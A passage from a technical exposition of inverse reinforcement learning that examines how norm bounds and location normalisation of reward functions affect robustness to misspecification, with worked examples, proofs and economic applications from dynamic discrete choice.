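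Inverse optimisation, which infers the costs that would make observed decisions optimal, has the same problem in a more general form. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, treats inverse reinforcement learning as a special case. If all costs are zero, every decision is optimal. A common remedy is to fix the size of the cost vector, for example by making the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. This rules out the all-zero vector but can leave another that also makes every decision optimal. Suppose a buyer has to divide a fixed order among three suppliers. Prices of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) meet the requirement, yet every division costs the same.

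Requiring a margin works better. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids R = 0 with constraints that make the observed actions strictly better than the alternatives. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) instead picks the compatible reward with the largest gap in return between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random. Margins and gaps are differences in value, so they are zero for every trivial reward, not just for R₀. However, these methods select a reward that favours the observed policy, so if a small error has already changed which action looks best, they will find a reward with a clear margin in favour of the wrong action.

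### The theorem about rewards of fixed length

Skalse and Abate proved that neither normalising all candidate rewards nor giving them a minimum Euclidean length fixes the problem near R₀ (Theorem 3 in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*).

Suppose the candidate set R̂ contains every reward function of Euclidean length ℓ, for some ℓ > 0, and possibly others. Then no continuous behavioural model on R̂ is ε/δ-separating for any ε < 1 and any δ > 0. Separation is equivalent to robustness, so the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, which are continuous, are not robust to perturbation on R̂.

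The proof hides a tiny preference inside a large trivial reward:

1. Choose a reward function R of length 1 at right angles to all trivial rewards. There is one, because the trivial rewards fill only a subspace.
2. For a small positive λ, take λR and −λR. They order policies in opposite ways, so their STARC distance is 1. They are too short to be of length ℓ.
3. Choose a trivial reward T of length ℓ produced by potential shaping, and shrink it slightly, to length √(ℓ² − λ²). Call the result T′.
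4. Add T′ to both rewards. T′ is at right angles to R, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of T′ + λR is (ℓ² − λ²) + λ² = ℓ², and the same holds for T′ − λR. Both rewards are therefore in R̂.
5. Adding T′ shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. The two orderings are still opposite, and the STARC distance is still 1.
6. Now let λ shrink. The two rewards are only 2λ apart, and both approach T. Because the model f is continuous, both policies approach f(T), and sooner or later they are less than δ apart.

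This differs slightly from the published proof, which chooses a new shaping term for each λ and then relies on one continuity threshold that works for all the pairs. Continuity alone doesn't always provide such a threshold, but it does on a sphere, which is closed and bounded, so the theorem still holds. Keeping T fixed avoids the issue.

The shaping term can be a constant. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, a reward of 0.05 on each of the 400 transitions has length 1.

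### Length one with two actions

The construction is easy to follow with one state and two actions. Take β = 1 and require every reward function to have length 1. Let k = √(0.5 − 0.0001), which is about 0.707, and consider

(k + 0.01, k − 0.01) and (k − 0.01, k + 0.01).

The squared length of each is 2k² + 2 · 0.0001 = 1, as required. The rewards differ by 0.02 in the first pair and by −0.02 in the second, so the agent takes the first action with probability 0.505 and 0.495 respectively. These are exactly the probabilities for (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01), the near-zero rewards that caused the problem earlier. The observer therefore needs as much data as before, and a slight habit in the agent's behaviour can still reverse its conclusion.

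Normalising can even create near-indifference where there was none. The three rewards in this table express the same preference and produce the same behaviour before each is divided by its length, but not afterwards.

| Reward | Probability of first action | Reward scaled to length 1 | Probability of first action after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.881 | (0.707, −0.707) | 0.804 |
| (3, 1) | 0.881 | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.653 |
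| (103, 101) | 0.881 | (0.714, 0.700) | 0.503 |

The larger the constant in the original reward, the less room the fixed length leaves for the difference between the actions.

### What a limit on raw length actually excludes

For the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, we can derive from the definitions exactly which behaviour each limit rules out. Shaping does not change the policy under either model, so R and its canonical part c(R) produce the same policy. If c(R) is shorter than ℓ, adding a shaping term of the right length gives a reward of length exactly ℓ with the same policy. If c(R) is longer than ℓ, no reward of length ℓ produces that policy, because c(R) is the shortest reward that shaping and redistribution can reach.

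Fixing the length at ℓ therefore keeps every near-indifferent agent and excludes those with the strongest preferences, which is the wrong way round. With two actions, β = 1 and length 1, the difference in reward is at most √2, so the model can only fit agents that take the first action between 19.6% and 80.4% of the time. This excludes the agent at 88.1%. If the observer raises β, the model can fit the reliable agents again, but it still includes those near 50:50.

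A minimum norm doesn't exclude any behaviour. However small the norm of c(R) is, adding a large enough shaping term brings the norm of the total reward above the minimum. The observer has a smaller set of reward functions to consider, but they still allow all the same policies, including those that reflect opposite preferences.

The bad cases may be rare. With two actions, the rewards of length 1 form a circle, and those whose entries differ by at most 0.02 make up about 0.9% of it. Skalse and Abate note that, in their framework, robustness on a smaller set of rewards gives a guarantee with high probability if the true reward almost certainly lies in that set and the algorithm only considers rewards in it. An observer who believed that all directions on the circle were equally likely could therefore exclude the 0.9% and accept the risk that the true reward is there.

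But that belief is hard to justify because it requires constants to be drawn at random along with everything else, and people who design rewards often include a fixed amount per step. If both rewards are around 100, any pair that differs by less than about 2.8 ends up in the bad 0.9% after scaling. This includes (103, 101), even though an agent with those rewards has a clear preference.

### Which restrictions fail

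The theorem applies whenever R̂ contains one whole sphere around zero, and most simple limits on size leave at least one:

- A fixed length leaves the sphere with that radius.
- A minimum norm leaves every larger sphere.
- A maximum norm leaves every smaller one, and a minimum combined with a larger maximum leaves those in between.
- Ng and Russell's box, extended to all transitions, leaves every sphere of radius up to r_max, since no entry of a vector can exceed the vector's length.

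Some restrictions remove part of every sphere, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to them. Many still fail, because the proof needs only one trivial reward T that can be approached from two opposite sides within R̂. For any non-trivial R, the rewards T + λR and T − λR have opposite orderings, but their policies converge to each other as λ shrinks. This is true at every trivial reward, not just R₀. With two actions, for example, the trivial rewards (k, k) form a line through the origin. A minimum norm removes a disc around the origin, but the line continues outside the disc, with opposite preferences on either side of the line. With 10 states and 4 actions, the trivial rewards form a 370-dimensional subspace.

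The same argument disposes of several other restrictions. (These are again derivations.)

**Non-negative rewards.** Zhu and colleagues mention that the box can run from 0 to r_max if the observer knows rewards are never negative. This box contains no whole sphere around zero, but it does contain the constant reward r_max/2, and small changes to it in either direction stay inside the box.

The same problem arises with other measures of length. If the absolute values of the entries must add up to 1, then with two actions, (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) both qualify, and they again give 0.505 and 0.495. In general, we can divide T + λR and T − λR each by its own size, however we measure it. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the ordering, and the two results still approach each other as λ approaches 0, as long as T has a positive size.

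**Scaling to the range from 0 to 1.** Subtracting the smallest entry and dividing by the range excludes all constant rewards, since their range is zero. This is enough with one state and two actions, because all trivial rewards are then constant. The only rewards left are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their policies are very different. With more states, some trivial rewards are not constant. For example, with γ = 0.9, a shaping function that is 1 in state A and 0 in state B gives −0.1 for staying in A, −1 for going from A to B, 0.9 for going from B to A and 0 for staying in B. The range is 1.9, so scaling roughly halves a tiny preference added to this reward and keeps its sign.

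Many methods assume that the reward depends only on the state, and this removes most of the 400 dimensions. But the assumption still allows constant rewards, and the observer can add a small state-dependent preference of either sign to a constant.

### When limiting the size does work

The argument fails if R̂ stays away from all trivial rewards, which linear features can ensure. Suppose that R = w · φ and that no combination of the features is trivial except the one with all weights zero. If we require w to have length 1, the canonical part of R can't get arbitrarily short. Its length is a continuous function of w on a closed and bounded set, so it has a smallest value, and that value isn't zero. Without the length requirement, w could shrink to zero and the original counterexample would return.

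It is easy to misjudge whether a set of features qualifies. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. Every cell belongs to exactly one region, so the 64 features always add up to 1. Setting all the weights to 1/8 therefore gives a weight vector of length 1 and a constant reward of 1/8. If one agent has the first weight slightly higher and the second slightly lower, and another agent has the reverse, the two have opposite preferences but behave almost identically, even with normalised weights.

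Abbeel and Ng gave each region only a 10% chance of a non-zero weight, so on average about 6 of the 64 carried any reward, and the true weights were far from this constant. They also ran a version in which the algorithm knew which regions these were and used only their features. As long as at least one region is left out, the remaining features can't combine into a non-zero constant. Any non-zero weights then make some regions better than others, so an agent that can steer between them can change its return. In this version, fixing the length of w keeps the candidates away from indifference. But the observer has to know which regions carry reward, because if one is left out, R̂ no longer contains the true reward function.

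## Removing the irrelevant part by normalising against a reference

Restricting the reward to a few features keeps the candidates away from indifference only if the observer knows which features matter. A more general approach allows any reward function and then removes the part that doesn't affect the ordering of policies. Papers often use "normalising the reward" to mean either this or fixing the reward's size. The first operation, location normalisation, picks one reward function from each set whose members differ only by a trivial reward. The second, scale normalisation, fixes how large the reward function is.

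The rewards (3, 1) and (103, 101) produce the same behaviour. Subtracting the second entry from both entries turns each reward into (2, 0), which also produces that behaviour. Dividing each reward by its length instead gives two rewards that produce different behaviour, as shown earlier. In *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, Gao (2026) defines a normalisation of an economic model as a rule that picks exactly one representative from each class of equivalent unknowns. Subtracting the second entry fits this definition. For a known β, dividing by the raw length does not, because it separates equivalent rewards and merges others, such as R and 2R, that predict different behaviour.

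### Three ways to choose a representative

It is easiest to work with r(s, a), the expected immediate reward of an action, averaged over next states. Redistribution leaves r(s, a) unchanged, so the only remaining freedom is shaping, which turns r(s, a) into

r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Since Φ has one free number per state, a location normalisation must impose one condition per state. With 10 states and 4 actions, r has 40 entries, and the 10 conditions leave the 30 dimensions that affect preferences.

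One option is to choose a reference action and set its reward to zero in every state. Economists often use an "outside option" for this, such as buying nothing. Taken literally, the condition means that the reference action is equally rewarding in every state, which can easily be false. For example, withholding treatment is not equally rewarding for a patient in pain and a healthy one.

Another option is to set the average reward under a reference policy μ to zero in every state. If μ always takes the same action, this reduces to the first option, and if μ picks all actions equally often, the rewards in each state add up to zero. Skalse and colleagues give a formula that does this for any reward function. It takes the expected reward of each action, adds γ times the expected value of the next state under μ, and subtracts the value of the current state under μ. The result measures how much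 better the action is than following μ, so its average under μ is zero.

The third option is to take the smallest member of the class, which is the canonical part c(R) if the class includes redistribution as well as shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) characterises the smallest reward within a shaping class as the only one that is "divergence-free". For ordinary Euclidean length, this means that the rewards on transitions out of each state sum to γ times the total on transitions into it. This option needs no reference action, but the result depends on how one measures length. Skalse and Abate prove that every weighted Euclidean length gives a unique smallest member, but that the length that counts only the largest entry does not.

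Suppose there is one state and three actions, with rewards (2, 1, 0). Using the third action as the reference leaves these rewards unchanged, since its reward is already zero. Using the first action gives (0, −1, −2). Setting the average over all actions to zero gives (1, 0, −1), as does choosing the smallest equivalent reward. The differences between the actions' rewards are the same in every case. With several states, these differences can change, because actions can lead to different states and shaping moves reward between a state and its successors.

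### Recovering the reward from choice probabilities

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how to compute such a representative from data, with a method called GenPQR. It uses the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1, and the observer supplies a reference policy μ and the average reward g(s) that μ earns in each state:

Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

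Setting g to zero gives the first two normalisations above.

The method starts from the reward u(s, a) = ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the observed policy π, which always fits that policy. An agent that had this reward and ignored the future would choose each action with probability exp(u) = π(a | s). In the entropy model, every state would then have the same value, ln Σₐ exp(u) = ln 1 = 0, so ignoring the future is optimal.

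Every other reward that fits π differs from u by shaping. To find the one that satisfies the condition, GenPQR solves

Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and μ chooses a′. The normalised reward is then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

The average of r under μ is g(s), since the first two terms cancel. Let W(s) be the average of Q under μ. Substituting the first equation into the second gives r = u − W(s) + γE[W(s′)], which is u plus a shaping term, so r still fits π.

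The equation for Q has exactly one bounded solution because γ is less than 1, so each application of the equation shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions. The result also requires ln π to be bounded, which rules out actions with zero probability, and the sampled states must cover the states that the agent can reach from them in one step. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves a similar uniqueness theorem and uses it to construct confidence intervals. The conditions above guarantee a unique representative, but it equals the agent's true reward only if the true reward satisfies the condition on μ and g.

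GenPQR first uses a classifier to estimate the probability of each action in each state. It then estimates Q over several rounds of regression, each predicting the right-hand side of the equation for Q using the previous estimate. An earlier method, DeepPQR, needs a reference action and learns part of the solution only from the occasions when the agent took it. In simulations with 200 trajectories, where the agent took the reference action 16% of the time, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a reference action chosen 25% of the time, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. The true reward of the reference action was zero in these simulations, so they test the estimation but not the effect of choosing a wrong reference.

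### Averaging over all the rewards that fit

An observer could also average over all reward functions that fit the behaviour instead of choosing a reference. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, do this to plan for an agent in a new environment. They look for the policy with the smallest average loss across the compatible rewards. The loss under one reward is the best possible return minus the chosen policy's return. The best possible return doesn't depend on the chosen policy, and the policy's return is linear in the reward, so they can find this policy by planning with the average reward, which they call the centroid.

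This average does not exist without a bound. With one state, two actions and β = 1, an agent that takes the first action 50.5% of the time could have the reward (k + 0.01, k − 0.01) for any k. These rewards form an infinite line, which has no midpoint.

A common remedy is to require every entry of the reward to lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies over others. The effect can be calculated from the definitions in the two-action case. If the two rewards differ by d, both stay within the limits only when |k| is at most 1 − |d|/2, so the compatible values of k span a range of length 2 − |d|. For the agent at 50.5%, d is 0.02 and the length is 1.98. For an agent at 87%, d is about 1.9 and the length is about 0.1. The bound therefore gives the nearly indifferent agent about twenty times the weight of the one with a clear preference.

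Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the value of each state and the advantage of each action. All policies whose probabilities stay above some minimum then get equal weight, provided that the limit on advantages is large enough. The centroids have simple formulas, up to positive scaling and a constant:

- for maximal causal entropy, ln π(a | s);
- for the Boltzmann-rational model, ln π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the highest action probability in that state;
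- for an optimal, deterministic agent, 1 for the action it takes and 0 for the others, in the states it visits.

The first two are location normalisations. Under either model, the policy determines the advantages and leaves only the value of each state undetermined. The bounds on these values are symmetric around zero, so the values average to zero and only the advantages remain. In the Boltzmann-rational case, this sets the reward of the agent's most frequent action in each state to zero.

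The averaging therefore builds in a convention that matters in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli test their method on a grid where the new environment reverses the arrow actions, so "left" moves the agent right. A centroid rewards "left" wherever the agent often chose it, whether the agent liked moving left or wanted to reach something on that side. They therefore describe their centroids as favouring policies that replay the demonstrated actions.

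### Tiny preferences become visible but stay in the candidate set

Location normalisation removes the large trivial reward that can hide a tiny preference. The earlier pair of length-one rewards, roughly (0.717, 0.697) and (0.697, 0.717), looked nearly identical. With the second action as the reference, they become (0.02, 0) and (−0.02, 0), which are plainly small and opposite. When g is zero, every trivial reward becomes the zero reward, because each class has only one representative and R₀ satisfies the condition. (If g is not zero, the trivial rewards still become a single reward, but not R₀. With one state and g = 1, for example, they all become a reward of 1 for every action.)

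However, the normalised reward can still be arbitrarily small. If r has an average of zero under μ, so do 0.01r and −0.01r. Location normalisation also does not make any behavioural model more robust, because shaping changes neither the policy under the three standard models nor the STARC distance between two rewards. A model is therefore ε/δ-separating on the normalised rewards exactly when it is ε/δ-separating on the full set, which continuous models are not.

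Applying GenPQR to the nearly indifferent agent shows the same thing. If γ = 0.9 and the classifier estimates probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, then u is (−0.683, −0.703). With the second action as the reference and g = 0, Q is (−7.01, −7.03) and the normalised reward is (0.02, 0). If a slight habit of pressing the right-hand button swaps the two probabilities, the method returns (−0.02, 0). Each reward fits its estimated policy perfectly, because for any policy that gives every action positive probability, there is a reward that fits it.

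The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* limits only the absolute error in the reward, so it still allows a reversal near zero, like the absolute guarantees discussed earlier. One of its terms grows with 1/√p, where p is a lower bound on the probability of every action, so that term is smallest for agents that are almost indifferent. Lazzati and Metelli's guarantees for estimated centroids are also absolute. Their limits on values and advantages are upper limits, so the zero reward is in the middle of the set they average over.

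### When the choice of reference changes predictions

The choice of reference doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the environment where the agent was observed. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that even ln π, without any normalisation, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. The result relies on the transition probabilities and discount factor staying the same. Economists usually want to predict how people would respond to a change, such as a tax or subsidy, and for some changes the reference affects the prediction.

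Their standard tool is dynamic discrete choice, in which people or firms repeatedly choose among a few options while looking ahead. Choices look random because unobserved shocks affect the payoff of each option. When these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as under maximal causal entropy. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) points out that choice data alone cannot refute the assumption that the reference payoff is zero, although this assumption may affect predictions.

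Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions are safe. Let rₐ be the list of payoffs of action a, with one entry per state, and Fₐ its table of transition probabilities. For a reference action J, the choice data imply

rₐ = Aₐ r_J + bₐ, with Aₐ = (I − γFₐ)(I − γF_J)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and bₐ comes from the observed choice probabilities and transitions. The data determine Aₐ and bₐ but leave r_J completely free. A prediction survives the choice of reference if it is the same for every r_J. Gao states the same test for economic models in general.

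The following predictions of behaviour always survive:

- adding an amount specified in advance to any payoff, for example a subsidy of 500 dollars;
- multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number;
- removing an action, if the states and the other actions' transitions stay the same.

The normalisation does not affect predictions about what the agent will do when a fixed, known amount is added to the reward. Choices reveal the difference in long-run value between always taking action a and always taking action J, and a known subsidy changes this difference by a known amount. The predicted effect of such a subsidy on the agent's welfare does not depend on the normalisation either.

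Predictions generally depend on the normalisation if the change alters the payoffs of different actions by different percentages, or if it alters the transition probabilities. A percentage change depends on where zero is set. Gao compares this to temperature. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvin. Predictions always depend on the normalisation if one group of agents is given another group's payoff for a single action, but not if it is given the other group's payoffs for all actions and both groups face the same transition probabilities.

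Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost while it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Setting the scrap value to zero makes "inactive" a reference action with payoff zero. The table compares the true payoffs with those estimated under each assumption. Before any subsidy, a firm outside the market enters with probability 73.0% when demand is low.

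| Payoffs used | Entry cost | Scrap value | Fixed cost | Entry probability with a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry probability with 10% off the entry cost | Change in the firm's value with 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 5.5 |
| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 0 | 6 | 80.3% | 72.5% | −0.3 |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 120 | 0 | 80.3% | 99.8% | 89.8 |

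All three rows fit the original behaviour perfectly and differ only by potential shaping with γ = 0.95. Φ is 0 for a firm that was inactive last period, and for a firm that was active it is 10 in the second row and −110 in the third. The fixed subsidy has the same effect in every row. The percentage subsidy should have the same effect as the fixed one, since 10% of the true entry cost is 0.9. But when the scrap value is set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so reducing it by 10% makes entry less attractive.

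The same reversal occurred with real data on American farmland. In the usual model, the payoff of leaving a field without crops includes no switching cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared this model with one that drops the restriction and uses land resale prices as evidence of what fields are worth to their owners. Both models estimated the long-run response of land use to crop returns at 0.57. The researchers then simulated a fertiliser tax by raising the cost of replanting in proportion to the estimated benefit of leaving a field fallow for a year. The usual model predicted 32% more cropland, and the model with resale prices predicted 16% less.

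With the restriction that leaving land without crops involves no switching cost, planting appears to cost $722 per acre right after a crop and $2,584 after a fallow year, so fallow land seems to have a negative benefit and the tax becomes a subsidy. With resale prices instead, the costs are $1,229 and $1,119. These estimates are imprecise and assume that a field's price equals its value to the owner. Still, the data rejected the restriction.

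Changes in transition probabilities can be safe if the observer knows more about the payoffs. In the firm example, Kalouptsidi and colleagues also changed how demand evolves, and all three sets of payoffs gave the same predictions because profits from demand were known separately and the firm's choices did not affect demand.

Averaging the reward over next states causes part of the difficulty with new transitions. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that rewards of the form R(s, a, s′) that differ by potential shaping remain equivalent under new dynamics. The term γΦ(s′) depends on the state the agent reaches, whereas its average in r(s, a) is calculated with the old transition probabilities. Keeping the next state in the reward solves only part of the problem, because behaviour does not reveal how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes.

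Evidence other than choices can replace the convention, as resale prices did for farmland. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes a simulation with 20 actions in which a second dataset records states and outcomes but not actions. The observer can use the average outcome in each state to estimate g(s), the average reward under the agent's own policy, instead of assuming it. With 100 trajectories of outcome data, this method was about as accurate as using a reference action whose true reward was zero. With 5,000, its mean squared error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for the reference action.

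## Bounding the part of the reward that affects behaviour

A limit on raw length fails because the trivial part of a reward function can take up all of the length. Location normalisation removes the trivial part, but what remains can still shrink to nothing. The two work when combined in the right order: first remove the trivial part, then limit the size of the rest. The observer chooses two numbers m and M, with 0 < m ≤ M, and admits a reward function R to the candidate set R̂ only if

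m ≤ ‖c(R)‖ ≤ M.

From here on, m is this lower bound and A is the number of actions. The trivial part of the reward can have any size. With one state and two actions, ‖c(R)‖ is |r₁ − r₂|/√2. The rewards (3, 1), (103, 101) and (1003, 1001) therefore all have ‖c(R)‖ = 1.41, and the observer must admit all of them or none. The reward (100.01, 99.99) has a raw length of 141, but its ‖c(R)‖ is only 0.014.

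### Why the two bounds are enough

If f is the Boltzmann-rational or the maximal causal entropy model, then for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f is ε/δ-separating on R̂, and therefore ε-robust to δ-perturbation. This is a derivation, not a published theorem. Skalse and Abate discuss restricting the size of rewards, but they consider only the raw length.

The proof is a compactness argument. It uses the fact that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains a minimum.

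1. Replace every R in R̂ by its canonical part. This changes neither the policy nor any STARC distance, because both ignore shaping and redistribution. The canonical parts form a thick shell: all vectors in the n(A − 1)-dimensional canonical subspace whose length is between m and M.
2. Consider all pairs (v₁, v₂) in the shell whose STARC distance is at least ε. The shell is closed and bounded, and the STARC distance changes continuously as long as neither vector is zero. So these pairs also form a closed and bounded set.
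3. The distance between the two policies, D(f(v₁), f(v₂)), is continuous on this set, so some pair has the smallest policy distance of all.
4. That distance cannot be zero. If it were, v₁ and v₂ would produce the same policy and could differ only by shaping and redistribution. But each reward function has just one canonical part, so v₁ and v₂ would be the same vector, at distance 0 rather than at least ε.
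5. Let δ be half of this smallest policy distance. Any two rewards more than ε apart then have policies more than δ apart.

The lower bound matters in step 2 because the STARC distance is discontinuous at zero. The upper bound keeps the shell bounded. The argument works for every continuous policy distance D that is zero only between identical policies.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about rewards of fixed length, which requires R̂ to contain every reward function of some raw length ℓ. Those reward functions include trivial ones, whose canonical part is zero, and the new R̂ excludes them. The theorem's proof used the rewards T′ + λR and T′ − λR, where R has length 1. Their canonical parts have length λ, so neither is in R̂ when λ < m.

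With two actions and β = 1, setting m to 1/√2 (about 0.71) makes the two rewards differ by at least 1, so the agent takes its preferred action at least 73.1% of the time. By the earlier formula, about 18 choices are enough to tell 73.1% from an even split, compared with 38,400 for 50.5%. A habit that shifts the frequency by one percentage point can't reverse the inferred preference.

The guarantee assumes that some reward function in R̂ fits the observed policy exactly, but a policy estimated from data often has no exact fit. In a short record, for example, the agent might take its preferred action only 60% of the time, which matches no candidate's policy. The observer can then choose the candidate whose policy is closest to the estimate. If the estimate is within δ/2 of the true policy, the chosen candidate's policy is also within δ/2 of the estimate. The chosen and true policies are then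 at most δ apart, so the inferred reward is still within ε of the true one, but the tolerance for error in the observed policy is halved.

### Why the upper bound is needed

Two actions don't need an upper bound, because raising the stakes only moves the two opposite policies further apart. With three actions the situation is different. Take the rewards

K(1, 0, −1) and K(1, −1, 0),

which agree that the first action is best but disagree about the other two. The angle between them is 60° for every positive K, so their STARC distance is always 0.5. The table shows what happens to the policies as K grows.

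| βK | Probability of second action under K(1, 0, −1) | Probability of third action under K(1, 0, −1) | Distance between the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.0024 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 0.0094 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 | 0.00006 |

At βK = 10, an agent with the reward K(1, 0, −1) takes its second choice about once in 22,000 decisions and its third about once in 485 million. All the evidence about how it ranks these two actions comes from its rare mistakes, and other kinds of mistake can easily outweigh that evidence. If the agent also takes the third action by accident once in 10,000 decisions, it takes that action more than twice as often as the second, and the observer concludes that it prefers the third. The inferred reward is then at a STARC distance of 0.29 from the true one, although the accidents change the policy by only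 0.00014.

A more extreme pair of rewards is K(1, 0.9, −1.9) and K(1, −1.9, 0.9). Two agents with these rewards both like the first action best, but one finds the second action almost as good and the third terrible, while the other feels the reverse. The rewards are 0.85 apart, yet at βK = 100 the agents' policies again differ by only 0.00006.

In the limit of large K, the Boltzmann-rational model becomes the optimality model, under which an agent's behaviour does not show how it ranks the actions it never takes. So a lower bound alone does not make the Boltzmann-rational model robust when there are three or more actions. A planner who can still choose the first action loses nothing by misjudging how the other two compare, but one who has to choose between the second and the third may pick the wrong one.

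### How large an error is safe?

Compactness shows that a suitable δ exists but doesn't give its value. For a single state, we can calculate a suitable δ because the Boltzmann-rational model has a simple inverse. Subtracting the average of the actions' log probabilities from each action's log probability gives exactly β · c(R). For example, the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have logarithms −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Subtracting their average, −1.41, gives (1, 0, −1), which is the first row of the table above.

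Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies of two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in R̂.

- Subtracting the average can only shorten a vector, so ‖c(R₁) − c(R₂)‖ is at most 1/β times the distance between the two lists of log-probabilities.
- The slope of the logarithm at p is 1/p. The distance between the lists is therefore at most ‖π₁ − π₂‖ / p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability in either policy.
- No two entries of c(R) differ by more than √2 · ‖c(R)‖, which is at most √2 · M. So the best action is at most exp(√2βM) times as likely as the worst, and p_min is at least exp(−√2βM) / A.
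- Scaling two vectors of length at least m to length one multiplies the distance between them by at most 2/m, according to the triangle inequality. The STARC distance halves the result, which leaves a factor of 1/m.

Together these steps give

STARC error ≤ policy error × A · exp(√2βM) / (βm).

A sharper version of the last step would halve the constant. The next table shows the multiplier for three actions and β = 1. Its fourth column gives the largest policy error for which the formula guarantees a STARC error of at most 0.1.

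| m | M | Multiplier | Policy error allowed for ε = 0.1 | A ratio that actually occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 11.5 | 0.0087 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 815 | 0.00012 | 151 |
| 5 | 5 | about 700 | 0.00014 | 46 |

In the second row, m and the allowed error are both about 70 times smaller than in the first. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of choices, the observer needs about 5,000 times as much data for the same guarantee. The third row has the tightest possible restriction, a fixed size for c(R), but still does badly because agents with such strong preferences rarely take their less valued actions. The first row is the best this formula can give for three actions. If m and M are equal, the multiplier is smallest when both are 1/(√2β).

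These multipliers are pessimistic because they combine the smallest size that the bounds allow with the smallest probability. The last column shows how pessimistic they can be, using rewards of length ℓ that point almost in the direction of (2, −1, −1), so the two worse actions have almost the same probability p. Tilting the reward slightly towards one of them changes the STARC distance by 1/(2βℓp) times as much as it changes the policy. This ratio is large when ℓ is small, because the agent is nearly indifferent, and when p is small, because the agent is nearly deterministic. In the first row, the true worst case is therefore between 3.1 and 11.5.

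The formula contains β only in the products βm and βM. The observer therefore doesn't have to know how strong the agent's preferences are in any absolute unit, only that its behaviour is neither too random nor too predictable. With one state, the observer can even estimate β‖c(R)‖ from the behaviour, as the length of the centred log-probabilities. For the agent at 50.5%, this length is 0.014, so short that a small error could reverse the result.

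A similar calculation works for n states under maximal causal entropy. The reward α ln π(a | s) produces the policy π, so its canonical part must equal c(R). If ‖c(R)‖ is at most M, no single transition is worth more than M, and no action has a probability below exp(−2M / (α(1 − γ))) / A. The steps above then give

STARC error ≤ policy error × √n · A · α · exp(2M / (α(1 − γ))) / m.

For the Boltzmann-rational model, α becomes 1/β and the multiplier gains a further factor of 1 + √A. The factor 1/(1 − γ) in the exponent has a large effect on the multiplier. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the multiplier is about 690 if m and M are both 0.05, but about 25 million if both are 0.71. Small rewards at each step can add up to a strong preference over a long horizon, so the upper bound has to be much tighter than with a single state. The 25 million is again a worst case, but it shows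 that knowing a δ exists can be of little practical use.

The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* has one term for the error in the estimated Q and another for the error in ln π, which grows with 1/(1 − γ). A lower bound on the length of the rewards' canonical parts, c(R₁) and c(R₂), can turn an absolute guarantee like this into a relative one. If ‖c(R₁) − c(R₂)‖ is at most e and both canonical parts have length at least m, the STARC distance is at most e/m.

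This conversion does not restore the guarantee in *Beyond Imitation*, because its target under the simplest penalty is the zero reward, which any positive m rules out. A penalty that is lowest at a different reward would require the observer to start with a guess about the agent's preferences.

### A test for rewards built from features

When R is a weighted sum of known features, R = w₁φ₁ + … + w_kφ_k, fixing the length of w keeps the candidate rewards away from trivial ones, which make all policies equally good, as long as only zero weights give a trivial reward. The minimum distance can be computed with linear algebra.

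Because projection is linear, c(R) is the same weighted sum of the projected features c(φ₁), …, c(φ_k). Put these k vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix C, so that c(R) = Cw. The smallest singular value of C, σ_min, is the length of the shortest vector Cw that any w of length one can produce, and the largest singular value, σ_max, is the length of the longest. So

σ_min · ‖w‖ ≤ ‖c(R)‖ ≤ σ_max · ‖w‖.

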